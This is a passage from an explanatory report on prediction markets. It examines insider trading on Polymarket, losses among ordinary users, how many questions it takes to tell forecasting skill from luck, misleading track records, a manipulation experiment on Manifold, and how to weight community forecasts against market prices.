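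Polymarket's records show only half of such a trade, so an arbitrageur who regularly buys there at prices below Kalshi's will look like a good judge of events. In a comment on *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Sam Tinnerholm, who works on software that compares exchanges, made this point and added an informal observation that prices for the same question often stay 3% to 8% apart for hours. But the average gap between Polymarket's and Kalshi's prices for Trump in 2024 was too small to cover the fees in this example.

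### How much comes from inside information?

In April 2026, US prosecutors charged an army sergeant, Gannon Van Dyke, with using classified information to make about $410,000 on Polymarket. They allege that he was involved in planning the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and that he bet on it beforehand. Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty. The Roosevelt Institute describes a second case, in which prosecutors charged a Google employee with using internal data to make over $1.2 million betting on the company's list of popular searches.

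The flipping test cannot detect a trader who bets on one event and leaves. Gómez-Cram's team describes three accounts that made a total of $626,484 by betting on Maduro's removal shortly before the operation. The test classifies all three as lucky winners. One of them made $409,882, about a dollar more than prosecutors say Van Dyke earned.

The researchers therefore used another rule to flag suspected insiders. The account had to open in the week before an event, trade only on that event, make a profit of at least $1,000 on at least $1,000 of trading, and then stop trading. This rule flagged 1,950 accounts with a median profit of $2,758. As Nechepurenko notes, it also fits newcomers who make one bet on a big news story and regular traders who open a new account for each bet. Because the rule includes only winners, the count can't be used to tell whether new accounts did better than chance.

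The suspected insiders moved prices 7 to 12 times as much per dollar as the skilled traders did, according to crypto.news. But the researchers considered the suspected insiders' trading too concentrated in particular events to explain Polymarket's overall accuracy.

Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) includes losing bets as well. The Collective, a research and advocacy group, looked at purchases of at least $2,500 within an hour at an average price of 35 cents or less. It found 66,425 of these longshot bets up to March 2026:

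| Subject | Longshot bets that won |
|---|---|
| All markets | 14% |
| Elections | 23.5% |
| Politicians' speeches | 23.6% |
| Military and defence | 51.8% |

If prices were calibrated, these bets would win at most 35% of the time, so the win rate on military bets is remarkable. But many of those bets depended on the same few events, which makes the win rate weaker evidence than the number of bets suggests. For example, a single US strike on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 settled three daily contracts as Yes, and eight wallets made $1.8 million from longshot bets on them.

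The Collective also found that winning longshot bets outnumbered losing ones during most of the last 12 hours before military markets closed. This is weaker evidence of inside information, because these markets can close early when the event happens. Anyone who bought Yes just before an early close would win, whether through knowledge or luck. Some buyers may have acted after the first news reports but before the contract settled.

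Comparing different kinds of market avoids part of this problem. In markets where the general public decides the outcome, mainly elections, 11% of wallets won at least 90% of their longshot bets, compared with 18% in markets where a small group or institution decides, such as a military command or central bank. Inside information may well explain some of the difference. But a wallet with only one or two bets can easily have a perfect record, and wallets in the two kinds of market may differ in how often they bet.

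The August follow-up, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk*, narrows the search to wallets that bet in few markets and win more than 75% of their longshots. The Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* reports that 152 such wallets in military markets won over $8 million, with an average return of 132%. That definition almost guarantees high returns, and Reuters reporter Douglas Gillison writes that the Collective accepts that luck may explain some of them. The definition also excludes Van Dyke, who built up his position more slowly.

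Well-timed winning bets can have explanations other than insider trading. After the New York Times raised questions about a Polymarket trader's winning Senate bets in November, Abrams (2026) examined the account's wider trading history in *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory* and found that it suggested other reasons for the bets.

Inside information probably explains only a small part of all profits. Akey and colleagues examined the most successful accounts and concluded that inside information was unlikely to explain their success. The Collective likewise found that large traders and bots, some of which seem to copy suspected insiders, take most of the overall profit from longshots.

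In markets on military action, even a few insiders are a serious problem for an outside forecaster. Someone who sells Yes at 10 cents because strikes are rare may be selling to a person who has seen the orders. The forecaster can be right about how often strikes happen and still lose money, because the insider buys only when a strike is coming.

### What do ordinary users lose?

Kalshi does not publish results for individual users, so the Roosevelt Institute looked at takers, the traders who accept prices others have posted, as a group. It estimated that they lost $583.5 million from July 2021 to mid-May 2026, or about 1.8% of the more than $32 billion they traded. Sports accounted for $371.6 million of the losses. Another $100 million or more came from complex contracts, including most parlays, which pay only if several events all happen.

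The Institute treats takers as ordinary users, but professionals also accept offers when they want to trade quickly. If those professionals made money, the remaining takers lost more than estimated. The estimate also leaves out ordinary users who post limit orders. The Institute had planned further analysis, but the company hosting the data closed public access and began charging $40,000 for it.

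Crane and Strumpf had records of individual traders on Kalshi's 2024 election markets. Users who traded once lost 55.9% of their money after fees, while those with more than 5,000 trades gained 1.5%. The election result accounts for almost all of the single-trade users' loss, so the gap is not strong evidence that experience improves returns. These users put 73% of their money on Harris. With Harris at 42 cents and Trump at 58, that split loses 53% if Trump wins and gains 74% if Harris wins. The most active traders leaned towards Trump, so the result helped them.

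The 2026 midterms attracted $2.7 billion in trading, compared with $8.5 billion for the 2024 elections (Radde, 2026, *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*). More than half of the Polymarket accounts that bet on the midterms lost money, and the top 1% took 91% of the profits, roughly $23 million (CBS News, *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*). Large stakes probably explain much of the concentration of profits, though the top 1% by profit may not be the same accounts as the 1% that held 68% of the betting in August.

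Most people's losses are small. Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026) followed 11,989 active accounts for six weeks in May and June. The typical user spent a little over $600 and lost less than $2, and 58% of users won or lost less than $100. Another 9% lost more than $1,000, and 7% gained that much. Pew found these accounts through recent trades on ten popular events, so its sample probably includes too many frequent traders.

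Trading more often did not protect users from losses. The typical account with at least 1,000 trades in those six weeks lost about $140. A third of these accounts lost more than $1,000, while 27% made more than $1,000. According to a Bloomberg analysis reported in BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds*, the roughly 5% of wallets that traded like bots made $131 million in total, most of which went to 823 accounts.

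## How much of a good track record is luck or selection?

Some of the people who made over $1,000 in Pew's sample of Polymarket accounts may be skilled traders, but others would have done that well by luck. The same doubt applies to a forecaster who has beaten the price on a few dozen questions.

### How many questions does it take to detect an edge?

A forecaster who correctly says 55% whenever a contract trades at 50 cents beats the market's Brier score by an average of 0.0025 per question on the 0 to 1 scale, with a standard deviation of about 0.05.

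To have an 80% chance of detecting this edge with a standard test at the 5% level, the forecaster needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 / 0.0025)² ≈ 3,100 independent questions

The 1.96 is the number of standard errors a lead must reach to count as significant, and the 0.84 raises the chance of reaching that threshold from 50% to 80%. At 30 new questions a month, collecting enough questions would take more than eight years.

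Larger edges are much easier to detect, because doubling the edge cuts the number of questions to about a quarter:

| Edge at a price of 50 cents | Average Brier gain | Questions, comparing Brier scores | Questions, placing equal bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.0004 | 19,600 | 4,900 |
| 5 points | 0.0025 | 3,100 | 780 |
| 10 points | 0.01 | 750 | 190 |
| 15 points | 0.0225 | 320 | 80 |
| 20 points | 0.04 | 165 | 40 |

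The last column is for a forecaster who buys one contract per question and measures profit before costs. This takes a quarter as many questions because it tests an easier claim. The forecaster in the example makes money if the events happen more than 50% of the time, but has a better Brier score than the price only if they happen more than 52.5% of the time. Polymarket's fee of 1.25 cents reduces this advantage, so detecting the five-point edge after the fee takes about 1,400 bets. The bets also have to be the same size, or a few large ones will dominate the result.

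It also takes about 1,400 questions to compare the price with the average of the price and the forecast, as Dana and colleagues did. The average's lead over the price is three-quarters as large as the forecast's, but it varies only half as much.

A hundred questions is a long record for most people, but it is weak evidence of skill. A forecaster with a true five-point edge will be ahead of the price after 100 questions about 69% of the time. Someone who says 55% when the true chance is 50% has no edge but will still be ahead 31% of the time. A reader who initially considers the two equally likely should be only 69% confident that a forecaster who finished ahead has the edge.

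Short records also exaggerate the skill of forecasters whose leads are statistically significant. Over 100 questions, a lead must average almost 0.01 per question to be significant, which is four times the average lead that a five-point edge produces. A forecaster with a five-point edge has only a 7% chance of getting such a result, and one who does will look far better than they are. The superforecasters' 17% lead over the market on 57 ForecastBench questions could overstate their skill for the same reason.

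Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* used simulations to measure how often a worse forecaster wins. One simulated forecaster always gave the true probability, and several rivals added random errors of different sizes to it. In a 50-question tournament, the rival with the largest errors beat the perfect forecaster about 8% of the time. A rival with errors half as large, off by 6.5 points on average, won about 24% of the time. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a standard test detected the difference less than half the time.

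All these figures assume independent questions. If the gains on any two of *m* questions have a correlation of *r*, the whole set is worth only

*m* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

independent questions. Good Judgment compared its forecasters with Polymarket on 16 Senate races. If the correlation between races was 0.3, which is plausible when one national swing affects them all, those races were worth about three independent questions. If the 3,100 questions came in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the forecaster would need about 8,700.

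Short-horizon questions produce results quickly, but many of those results may be related. Someone who forecasts the temperature in ten cities every day will have 300 results in a month, but a single heat wave may determine a good share of them.

### What does luck alone produce?

If 1,000 people without any skill each make 50 even bets, they win 25 on average, but the top 2% win about 33 or more, and the luckiest person typically wins 36. At 50 cents a contract, 33 wins is a return of 32% before costs. In their next 50 bets, the same top 2% will win 25 on average, like everyone else. This fall, called regression to the mean, happens whenever luck contributes to the results used to pick the winners.

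Even if some of the 1,000 are skilled, luck can still produce most of the best records. Suppose 100 of them win 55% of their bets in the long run and the other 900 have no skill. About eight of the skilled bettors will win 33 or more out of 50, but so will about 15 of the others. Only about a third of these 23 are skilled, and all 23 together will average about 26 wins each in the next round.

Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments that score probability forecasts, each with 300 contestants and 100 questions. Each contestant's forecasts missed the true probability by a fixed amount, too high or too low at random, from almost nothing for the best contestant to 30 percentage points for the worst. The winner was most likely to rank around 100th in true accuracy, and the very best forecasters never won.

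The best contestants give nearly the same forecasts, so they get nearly the same scores. Contestants who miss by about 10 points disagree with each other much more, and there are many of them, so a few will happen to miss toward the actual outcome on most questions. Skill counts for more in a contest between two people. Someone who misses by 10 points beats someone who misses by 15 in 78% of the simulated tournaments.

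Suppose 50 contracts trade at 50 cents and each has exactly a 50% chance of paying out. If 1,000 people forecast 40% or 60% at random for each one, about 240 of them will have a better Brier score than the price. A contest with many entrants will therefore almost always produce people who beat the market, even if nobody can do it except by luck.

Aldous accepts that real contestants, unlike simulated ones, read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so their forecasts scatter less. In simulations where even the best contestant missed by 15 points, better forecasters won more often, but many winners still came from outside the top few.

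### Do the same forecasters keep doing well?

Luck did not explain all the differences between forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, since their rankings in one season were related, though not closely, to their rankings in the next. Atanasov and colleagues found a correlation of 0.38 between people's rankings in consecutive seasons of the prediction polls and 0.20 in the markets. Someone who beat 90% of the others in a poll could expect to beat about 65% of them the next season. A trader who did equally well in a market could expect to beat about 58%, not much more than the 50% expected from luck alone.

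Markets probably ranked people less reliably because they used earnings, which can depend on one large bet. Both correlations leave out anyone who reached the top 2%, changed systems or dropped out. Leaving out the best performers usually lowers a correlation, so persistence among all forecasters was probably higher. For all forecasters, AI Impacts cites a figure of 0.65 from *Superforecasting*, a book co-written by Philip Tetlock, who co-led the project.

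The highest estimate comes from splitting one set of questions at random. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), a review of such studies, reports a correlation of 0.75 between people's scores on the two halves, which had about 21 questions each. But both halves covered the same period, so someone who followed the news closely that year, or understood one long-running crisis, would do well in both. The lower correlations between seasons are a better guide to how well a past record predicts future performance. In a later US government tournament, the correlation between scores on two sets of questions was 0.36 in one season and 0.54 in the next.

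The best traders may still be a good choice despite the weak correlation among ordinary traders. In the project's third season, all the superforecasters worked in team polls, including 21 who had qualified as traders. Atanasov and colleagues found that these former traders scored about 0.191 on the 0 to 2 scale, compared with 0.193 for those who had qualified in team polls and 0.196 for those who had forecast alone. With so few former traders, their true accuracy could have been somewhat better or worse than the others'. Still, the people selected for their success in the market could evidently state good probabilities as well as trade.

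Superforecasters who had already spent a season in the elite teams scored about 0.171, better than any of these newcomers. They may have learned from the experience, or those who stayed may have been the most committed. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, likewise report that superforecasters stayed highly accurate two years in a row, although regression to the mean should have made them worse.

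If superforecasters had been selected purely by luck, they would have dropped back to average, so the fact that they stayed above it is strong evidence of skill. Luck may still have played a part, because they also gained better teammates, which could have offset a decline. Separating the effects of luck and teammates would require leaving some of the top performers in their old teams.

AI Impacts also quotes the book's estimate that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. It is unclear what this figure measures because, according to Atanasov and colleagues, superforecasters kept the title unless they dropped out or asked to rejoin the ordinary crowd. The figure would be remarkable if it meant that 70% finished in the top 2% again.

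Smaller tournaments provide little evidence either way. *Human judgement forecasting tournaments* describes two COVID-19 forecasting tournaments with public health practitioners in England. People's results in the first had almost no correlation with their results in the second, but only nine people took part in both. With so few, even a correlation of 0.6 would not be statistically significant.

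Most of the project's questions were open for months, so its rankings are indirect evidence of skill on questions that resolve within weeks. The project's researchers, quoted by AI Impacts, say that people who were more accurate on short questions also tended to be more accurate on long ones, which is encouraging. But the rankings compare forecasters with each other, so a forecaster could be more accurate than most of the others every year and still be less accurate than the market price.

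### Repeat winners in public contests

The blog Astral Codex Ten runs a yearly forecasting contest whose results can be compared with a market's. In 2023, about 3,300 people answered 50 questions about the coming year. Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024) reports that five of the top 15 from 2022 entered again and finished at the 88th percentile on average. Five people without skill would average the 50th percentile and would very rarely reach the 88th. But the five had been in the top 3% of 508 entries the year before, so part of their 2022 success was luck.

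Prices on the play-money site Manifold would have placed at the 89th percentile. The returning winners, whom an observer in 2022 might have chosen to follow, were therefore about as accurate on average as a market anyone could look up.

A few people have done better than that more than once. Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2022?* reports that Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, came 7th in 2022. In 2023 he outscored all but four of more than 4,000 entries. He entered a version of the contest that let people see other forecasts and market prices before making their own forecasts. He started from Manifold's prices and the superforecasters' answers, then changed the forecasts he strongly disagreed with.

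This is some of the best evidence that an individual can improve on a market price, but it comes from one set of 50 questions. The timing also favours him a little, because the blog scored Manifold somewhere between its January and February results, while Karger's version of the contest closed in February.

Peter Wildeford, another superforecaster, came 20th in 2022 and 65th out of about 3,300 in 2023. He then won the 2025 contest against 2,974 others, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* (2026). Luck could easily explain any one of these results, but it is very unlikely to explain all three.

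None of these contests was short-horizon, since people forecast early in the year on events up to December. Metaculus's quarterly tournaments come closer. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that Metaculus's professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, beat AI systems by a large margin in four quarterly comparisons. These people were picked in advance and succeeded repeatedly, although AI systems matched them in summer 2026. The comparisons did not include market prices.

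### How can a record mislead?

A good score may come from answering easy questions. If prices are calibrated, someone who copies them on contracts at 95 cents will have a Brier score of about 0.05, and someone who copies them at 50 cents will score 0.25, though neither has any skill. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017), in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, point out that scoring rules use only the forecasts and don't account for which questions a person chose to answer.

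Subtracting the price's score deals with this example, but whoever writes the questions can still influence the result. A comment in *Superforecasters learning to choose easier questions* suggests that a forecasting firm could learn to ask questions that look harder than they are. Suppose a firm asks each month whether any of 20 governments will fall. A market with few traders prices each at 6 cents, and the true chance of each is 1%. The firm says 1% every time and beats the price on nearly every question. The firm has found a real error in those prices, but its record isn't evidence that it can forecast a close election.

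Comparing a forecast with an old price can make a forecaster with no edge appear to have one. Suppose a contract on an interest-rate cut trades at 60 cents overnight. A weak jobs report comes out in the morning, and the price rises to 75 cents. A forecaster who then says 75% has only copied the market, but appears to beat the overnight price. If 75% is right, the apparent gain in Brier score averages 0.15² = 0.0225, nine times the gain from a real five-point edge over a price of 50 cents.

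Some forecasts are made after the outcome is known. In *Are "superforecasters" a real phenomenon?*, a tournament forecaster describes updating once an event had or hadn't happened, a couple of days before the question closed. This noticeably improved scores that were averaged over time. For example, on a 20-day question, someone who says 50% for 18 days and 100% for the last two, after the event has happened, gets an average Brier score of 0.225 instead of 0.25 (lower is better). That 10% improvement comes entirely from reading the news.

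Forecasters can also publish their successes and leave out the rest. Suppose a forecaster with no skill says 55% on 100 questions with a true chance of 50%, and half the events happen. Over all 100 questions, the forecaster scores slightly worse than the price. If the forecaster publishes all 50 successes and only 10 of the failures, the average lead over the price becomes 0.031 per question, about 12 times that of someone with a real five-point edge.

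Someone with enough accounts can produce a perfect record without deleting any forecasts. Four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible combinations of answers, so a person with 16 accounts can post a different combination from each. One account will get all four right, and its owner can show the public only that one.

Counting every daily update as a success makes a small sample look large. Karvetski's comparison of superforecasters with Polymarket covered 1,756 days but only 25 central-bank meetings. If the lead for each meeting were the same every day, treating the days as independent would make the margin of error about eight times too small. A lead of half a standard error, which is almost no evidence of a real difference, would then look like a lead of four, which would seem conclusive.

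Finally, a track record can look good because someone picked the best of many forecasters after seeing the results. If none of the 527 entries that Dominus tested on ForecastBench had an edge, about 13 could still be expected to look significantly better than the market before any correction for multiple testing. Dominus made this correction, but journalists who profile successful forecasters rarely do. The same problem arises when one forecaster tries several methods, subjects or periods and reports the most successful.

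### What would a convincing record look like?

Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026) describes rules that prevent some of these problems. The organisers took a snapshot of everyone's forecasts on 17 January and rank people only on that, though people can keep updating their forecasts during the year. A test against short-horizon prices would also need to score only the forecasts recorded on a set date, with new questions every month and a record of the market price.

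The forecaster should first fix a rule for choosing questions. It could cover every political and economic contract on Kalshi that closes within 30 days and has a bid-ask spread of at most four cents. At noon on the first of each month, they would publish a time-stamped probability for each of these contracts, with no way to edit it later. If they skipped one, the market price would count as their forecast, so they would gain nothing by leaving out hard questions.

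When a forecast is made, a program should save the market's best bid and ask in the same minute. To beat the market, the forecast needs a better Brier score than the midpoint, while the bid and ask show whether anyone could have traded on it at a profit. Each question should count once, however often the forecaster later revised the forecast, and related contracts should be grouped when calculating the margin of error. Every result should stay public, including those from earlier accounts and abandoned methods.

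The forecaster should also decide in advance when the test ends. Someone without an edge who checks for a significant difference after each of ten equal batches of questions, and stops as soon as one appears, has about a 19% chance of finding one, compared with 5% for a single check at the end. Some statistical methods allow constant checking, but they require stronger evidence at each check.

Even a record like this needs a second test if it is the only reason people noticed the forecaster. To allow for picking the best of 1,000 people, the usual threshold of p = 0.05 would have to fall to 0.00005, and a forecaster with a five-point edge would then need about 9,500 questions. It is much easier to use the first period to choose one person and then judge them only on questions from a later period. That test needs the ordinary 3,100 questions for a five-point edge, or 750 for a ten-point edge.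 If the monthly list were worth 30 independent questions, collecting 750 would take about two years.

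## How should one use online forecasting communities?

Few people who post forecasts online have a record long enough to pass that test, and someone who needs a probability this week can't wait two years for a forecaster to build one. That person usually has a market price, perhaps a forecast from Metaculus or Manifold, and some people's arguments about both. They have to decide when to use the market price as it is and how far to adjust it when they don't.

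### Which communities leave a record?

Metaculus keeps the history of its Community Prediction, so outsiders can score it. *Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions* reports that its Brier score was 0.127 on the 0 to 1 scale, evaluated over the whole time questions were open. A second forecast, which Metaculus calculates by another method, scored 0.122. According to a comment on Astral Codex Ten, Metaculus forecasters receive scores and medals and build a track record.

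Manifold's records are even more detailed because every order is public and time-stamped. An outsider can reconstruct the price at any moment and list each user's bets. But a bet is a less precise record of someone's belief than a forecast, since a person who buys Yes at 40% might believe the probability is 45% or 90%.

The comments under Polymarket contracts are public too, but a comment like "no chance" can't be given a Brier score because it doesn't state a numerical probability. Posts on X, Substack and Discord are the hardest to score. Some writers give a probability and a date, and a few, like Nate Silver, publish forecasts for a full list of races. But most choose their questions as they go, and they can edit or delete a post that turns out badly.

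### How do the sites compare on the same questions?

The website Brier.fyi links questions that appear on more than one of Kalshi, Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus, then compares the sites' scores. Its creator, wasabipesto, reports in *Calibration City* that no site scores best on every topic. Kalshi leads overall, but only by a few percent. Kalshi and Polymarket do well on sports, and Metaculus does best on science. A month before closing, 62% of markets were within 30 percentage points of the outcome, which means a Brier score of 0.09 or better.

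These results cover 931 linked markets, which means at most 465 questions if each site's version of a question is counted separately. If two sites typically disagree by ten percentage points, luck alone would shift the average difference between their scores over 465 questions by about 0.005, or 3% of a Brier score of 0.15. Kalshi's lead is therefore little reason to prefer it on a question that several sites cover.

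*Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs. Manifold Markets* shows a clearer difference on 64 questions that a bot copied from Metaculus to Manifold. Over the time each question was open on both sites, Metaculus scored 0.084 on average and Manifold 0.107 (lower is better), and Metaculus did better on 48 of the 64. The author worked for Metaculus, and the person who ran the bot picked questions by personal preference. Many were about the war in Ukraine, so the results are far from independent. Metaculus also had many more forecasters, and one commenter thinks some of the Manifold markets had fewer than ten trades.

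A reader would probably have done better with Metaculus alone than by averaging the two sites' forecasts. The sites' scores differed by 0.023, so the average would have beaten Metaculus only if their forecasts differed by more than about 21 percentage points on a typical question, and the forecasts usually followed similar paths.

A site's own accuracy report is a poor substitute for comparing sites on matched questions. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) uses 1,141 markets from the forecasting site's 12-year history, but the questions differed across Hypermind, Polymarket and Kalshi.

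Questions with the same title can resolve differently. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* discusses a contract on whether Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would be out of power. The contract also covered anything that prevented him from fulfilling his duties, which, read literally, might include being stuck in a lift for half an hour. Kalshi has a staff member decide such cases, while Polymarket uses a much more complicated procedure.

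*Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026) finds lasting gaps between Kalshi's and Polymarket's prices, even for the 2024 US presidential election. It traces them to differences in the rules, separate groups of traders and obstacles to arbitrage. A reader should compare the two markets' wording and deadlines before treating a gap of a few points as a disagreement about the event.

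### Personal goals on Manifold

Manifold's users can open markets about themselves, such as whether they will go to the gym three times this week. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared 6,150 of these personal markets with 6,272 markets on outside events. Half of the personal markets lasted less than 24 days. Final prices across all the personal markets averaged 49.4%, but only 45.0% of the markets resolved Yes, a gap of 4.4 points. For outside events, the gap was 0.9 points.

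The error is larger when the outcome is in doubt. In personal markets with final prices between 20% and 80%, the price was too high by 9.4 points on average. Personal markets priced at 50% a week before closing resolved Yes 39% of the time, compared with 48% for markets on outside events at the same price.

Nearly all of these markets opened at Manifold's default of 50%, so the error came from trading. On the first day, other users lowered the prices of outside events by 4.5 points on average, towards their base rates, but lowered the prices of people's own goals by only 0.8 points. Chen and colleagues found no clear overpricing when the question named something the person would not want, such as falling ill or breaking a streak.

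The correction came late, and trades by the person the market was about supplied 38% of the price's total movement towards the right answer. In markets on outside events, the creators' trades supplied 9%. Users who had interacted with the person before did no better than strangers.

A reader who sees a personal market at 50% should probably estimate about 40% instead. Across all personal markets, though, this kind of correction barely improves accuracy. When Chen and colleagues fitted one to markets that had resolved before 2025 and tested it on later ones, the Brier score fell from 0.141 to 0.139, which could be luck. The prices were poor mainly because they didn't distinguish the people who would succeed from those who wouldn't. Chen and colleagues suggest that asking the person about their progress would help more than attracting extra traders, but they haven't tested this.

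*Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* describes a more extreme case, 6,082 markets tagged as New Year's resolutions for 2024. Only 16% resolved Yes, and three days after opening, their prices scored worse than forecasting 16% for every market. The author later accepted a criticism of how the post selected markets and planned to withdraw the post, so these figures are only a rough indication.

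### How long does one bet distort a price?

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, placed bets in Manifold markets to see whether other traders would reverse the price changes. They randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. In one group they bought Yes until the price rose by five points, in another they bought No until it fell by five, and they left the third alone. No bet cost more than 200 mana, which sold for $2 at the time.

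| Time after the bets | Gap between the Yes and No groups |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 1 week | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

The bets contained no information, yet more than half of their effect remained after 60 days. Markets with at least the median number of traders reversed 33% of the change within a week, and the rest reversed 17%. Markets on questions that Metaculus also covered reversed 47%, compared with 23% for the others, perhaps because traders had another forecast to check. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.096).

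For someone who only wants a forecast, the error is small. After a week, each price was still off by about 3.75 points, which adds 0.0014 to the expected Brier score if the original price was right. But a reader shouldn't treat a recent five-point move in a quiet market as news. If the price chart shows that a single bet caused the move and nothing relevant happened that day, the earlier price is probably the better forecast.

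The experiment excluded markets due to end within 30 days, and prices may recover faster in those. In a follow-up, Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices by four points in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency convertible into dollars. Traders again undid only part of the change within six days. Nobody has run such an experiment on the biggest contracts on Kalshi or Polymarket, where moving the price by five points would cost far more.

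### Does discussion predict price reversals?

*The Conversation Turns First* (Sultan, 2026) examined whether comments under Polymarket contracts help predict a change in the leading outcome, the one priced above 50 cents. The data include 63,720 comments from about 80 non-political markets, divided into six-hour blocks. A language model labelled each comment as supporting one outcome, supporting the other, or neutral.

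Commenters tended to turn against the leader during the day before it lost its lead. This happened in 23 of the 27 markets with enough data, even though the comparison used only times when the price was below 30 cents or above 70 cents.

Yet the comments hardly helped to predict individual reversals. Sultan used a statistical model to pick the 10% of commented blocks with the highest predicted chance of a reversal within 24 hours. When the model used only prices and trades, 172 of its 380 picks were right. Adding the comments raised that to 178, an improvement too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the model's accuracy came from how close the price already was to 50 cents. The overall balance of opinion in a thread also predicted the winning outcome no better than chance.

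The number of comments was more informative than their content, because it predicted heavy trading almost as well as past trading did. A sudden burst of comments is therefore a good reason to check the news, but not to change a forecast. Counting how many commenters favour each side is a waste of time. A comment that links to a court filing or points out a detail in the rules can still be useful, but Sultan's labels don't separate such comments from those that only cheer for one side.

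### What is left after copying a successful trader?

Polymarket's trades are public, so one can copy accounts with good records. Jia and Sun (2027) tried this in October 2026 in *Beyond Profit Rankings*, a paper for a conference next year. They looked for wallets that had been profitable in one subject over the last 180 days, with a win rate of at least 65% on 20 or more events and winnings at least 1.2 times as large as losses.

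When one of these wallets bought a contract, their program tried to buy $1 of the same contract within five minutes, paying at most five cents more than the wallet had. It made 20 real purchases for about $20 and lost $3.04. The blockchain typically confirmed a purchase just under two minutes after the original trade, and the median price was one cent worse per contract.

Jia and Sun list ten of the purchases in detail. On a total stake of roughly $10, fees came to about 19 cents and worse prices cost about 9 cents. The copied traders would therefore have needed an edge of about 3% of the stake for a follower to break even.

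If the other ten purchases cost about the same, fees and delays explain less than a fifth of the loss. The rest came from contracts that lost value, which could easily be bad luck. For 20 bets of $1 each on contracts priced at 50 cents and held until they resolve, the standard deviation of the total profit is about $4.50.

A simulation that ran alongside the real trades finished $44.18 ahead after 283 purchases. One bet on the cryptocurrency Ether made $56.07, and without it the simulation would have lost $11.89. Anyone who advertises a copying strategy should therefore show the result without its best trade.

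Wallets that made money one week had 2.6 times the odds of making money the next. But the pattern weakened considerably when Jia and Sun left out wallets whose first-week profit was exactly zero, many of which may not have been trading. Someone who copies a wallet's bets also doesn't know the reasons for them, so they can't tell when those reasons no longer apply.

### When should one start from the price?

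In the last month before an event, a real-money price with a small gap between bid and ask is usually the best place to start, because traders can read every public forecast before they bet. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) reports that market prices predicted the next day's high better than public weather forecasts did. But disease models beat the prices in the flu markets of early 2026, so it is still worth looking for a specialist forecast.

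The gap between bid and ask is a better guide to how accurate a market price is than the amount of money traded. Asterisk found that contracts with more trading were more accurate only if they lasted at least 90 days. For shorter contracts, trading volume had no statistically significant relationship with accuracy a week or a month before they resolved. One possible reason is that popular short contracts attract people who bet for entertainment. The evidence for the gap comes from the Good Judgment Project's markets, where traders' stated beliefs did better against the price when the gap was wide.

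Prices may still be unreliable when there is very little trading. In 2021 Kalshi ran weekly contracts on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations that attracted an average of $8,000 each. A week before the Omicron variant arrived, one on German case numbers traded at 3%, and it resolved Yes. One such miss proves little, but Asterisk counts several big ones among these contracts. Crane and Strumpf attribute the poor prices in Kalshi's 2024 House district markets to the small amounts at stake. In markets like these, a Metaculus forecast with many recent contributors deserves at least as much weight as the price.

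Similar caution applies to new markets. In Chen and colleagues' data on outside events since 2025, Manifold's prices scored 0.183 a day after opening and 0.062 at the end. A constant forecast of the base rate would have scored about 0.245. A price near 50% on a new Manifold market may be the default that nobody has changed.

Community forecasts are also worth using for unusual questions, such as scientific ones, because Metaculus did best on them in Brier.fyi's comparison, and for long-horizon questions, where tied-up money can distort prices and prediction polls have had their largest lead. For these questions, it is worth checking when people last updated their forecasts, because an old forecast can miss news that traders have already used.

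### How much weight should each forecast get?

The best weights depend on how wrong each forecast tends to be. Suppose the price is typically off by *s* points and the community by *c*, and their errors are unrelated. The expected squared error is smallest when the community gets a weight of

*s*² / (*s*² + *c*²)

If the price is typically off by 5 points and the community by 10, the community gets 25/125, or a fifth, of the weight. The combined forecast is then off by about 4.5 points. A plain average would be off by 5.6, slightly worse than the price alone. If both are typically off by 5 points, a plain average reduces the error to 3.5.

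Community members can usually see the market price, so their errors are often correlated with the market's. This correlation reduces the weight that the less accurate forecast should get. In the first example, the best weight for the community forecast is zero if the correlation is 0.5.

Nobody knows these numbers for a particular question, so the weights have to be rough. A plain average of the community forecast and the market price is sensible when the market is thin or new, or when the event is months away. In a busy market during the last month, a weight of a quarter to a third on the community forecast is probably enough. This fits the Good Judgment Project's results, in which averaging beliefs with prices helped much more in the first half of a question's duration than in the second. On the last day, a forecaster rarely has reason to depart from a busy market's price.

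For very unlikely events, the method of averaging also matters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that Samotsvety, a small team of successful forecasters, drops its members' most extreme forecasts and takes the geometric mean of the remaining odds. For two forecasts, this means multiplying their odds and taking the square root, so 2% and 20% combine to about 7%, whereas their plain average is 11%. The two methods give nearly the same answer when the forecasts are between 30% and 70%.

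### When one person disagrees with the price

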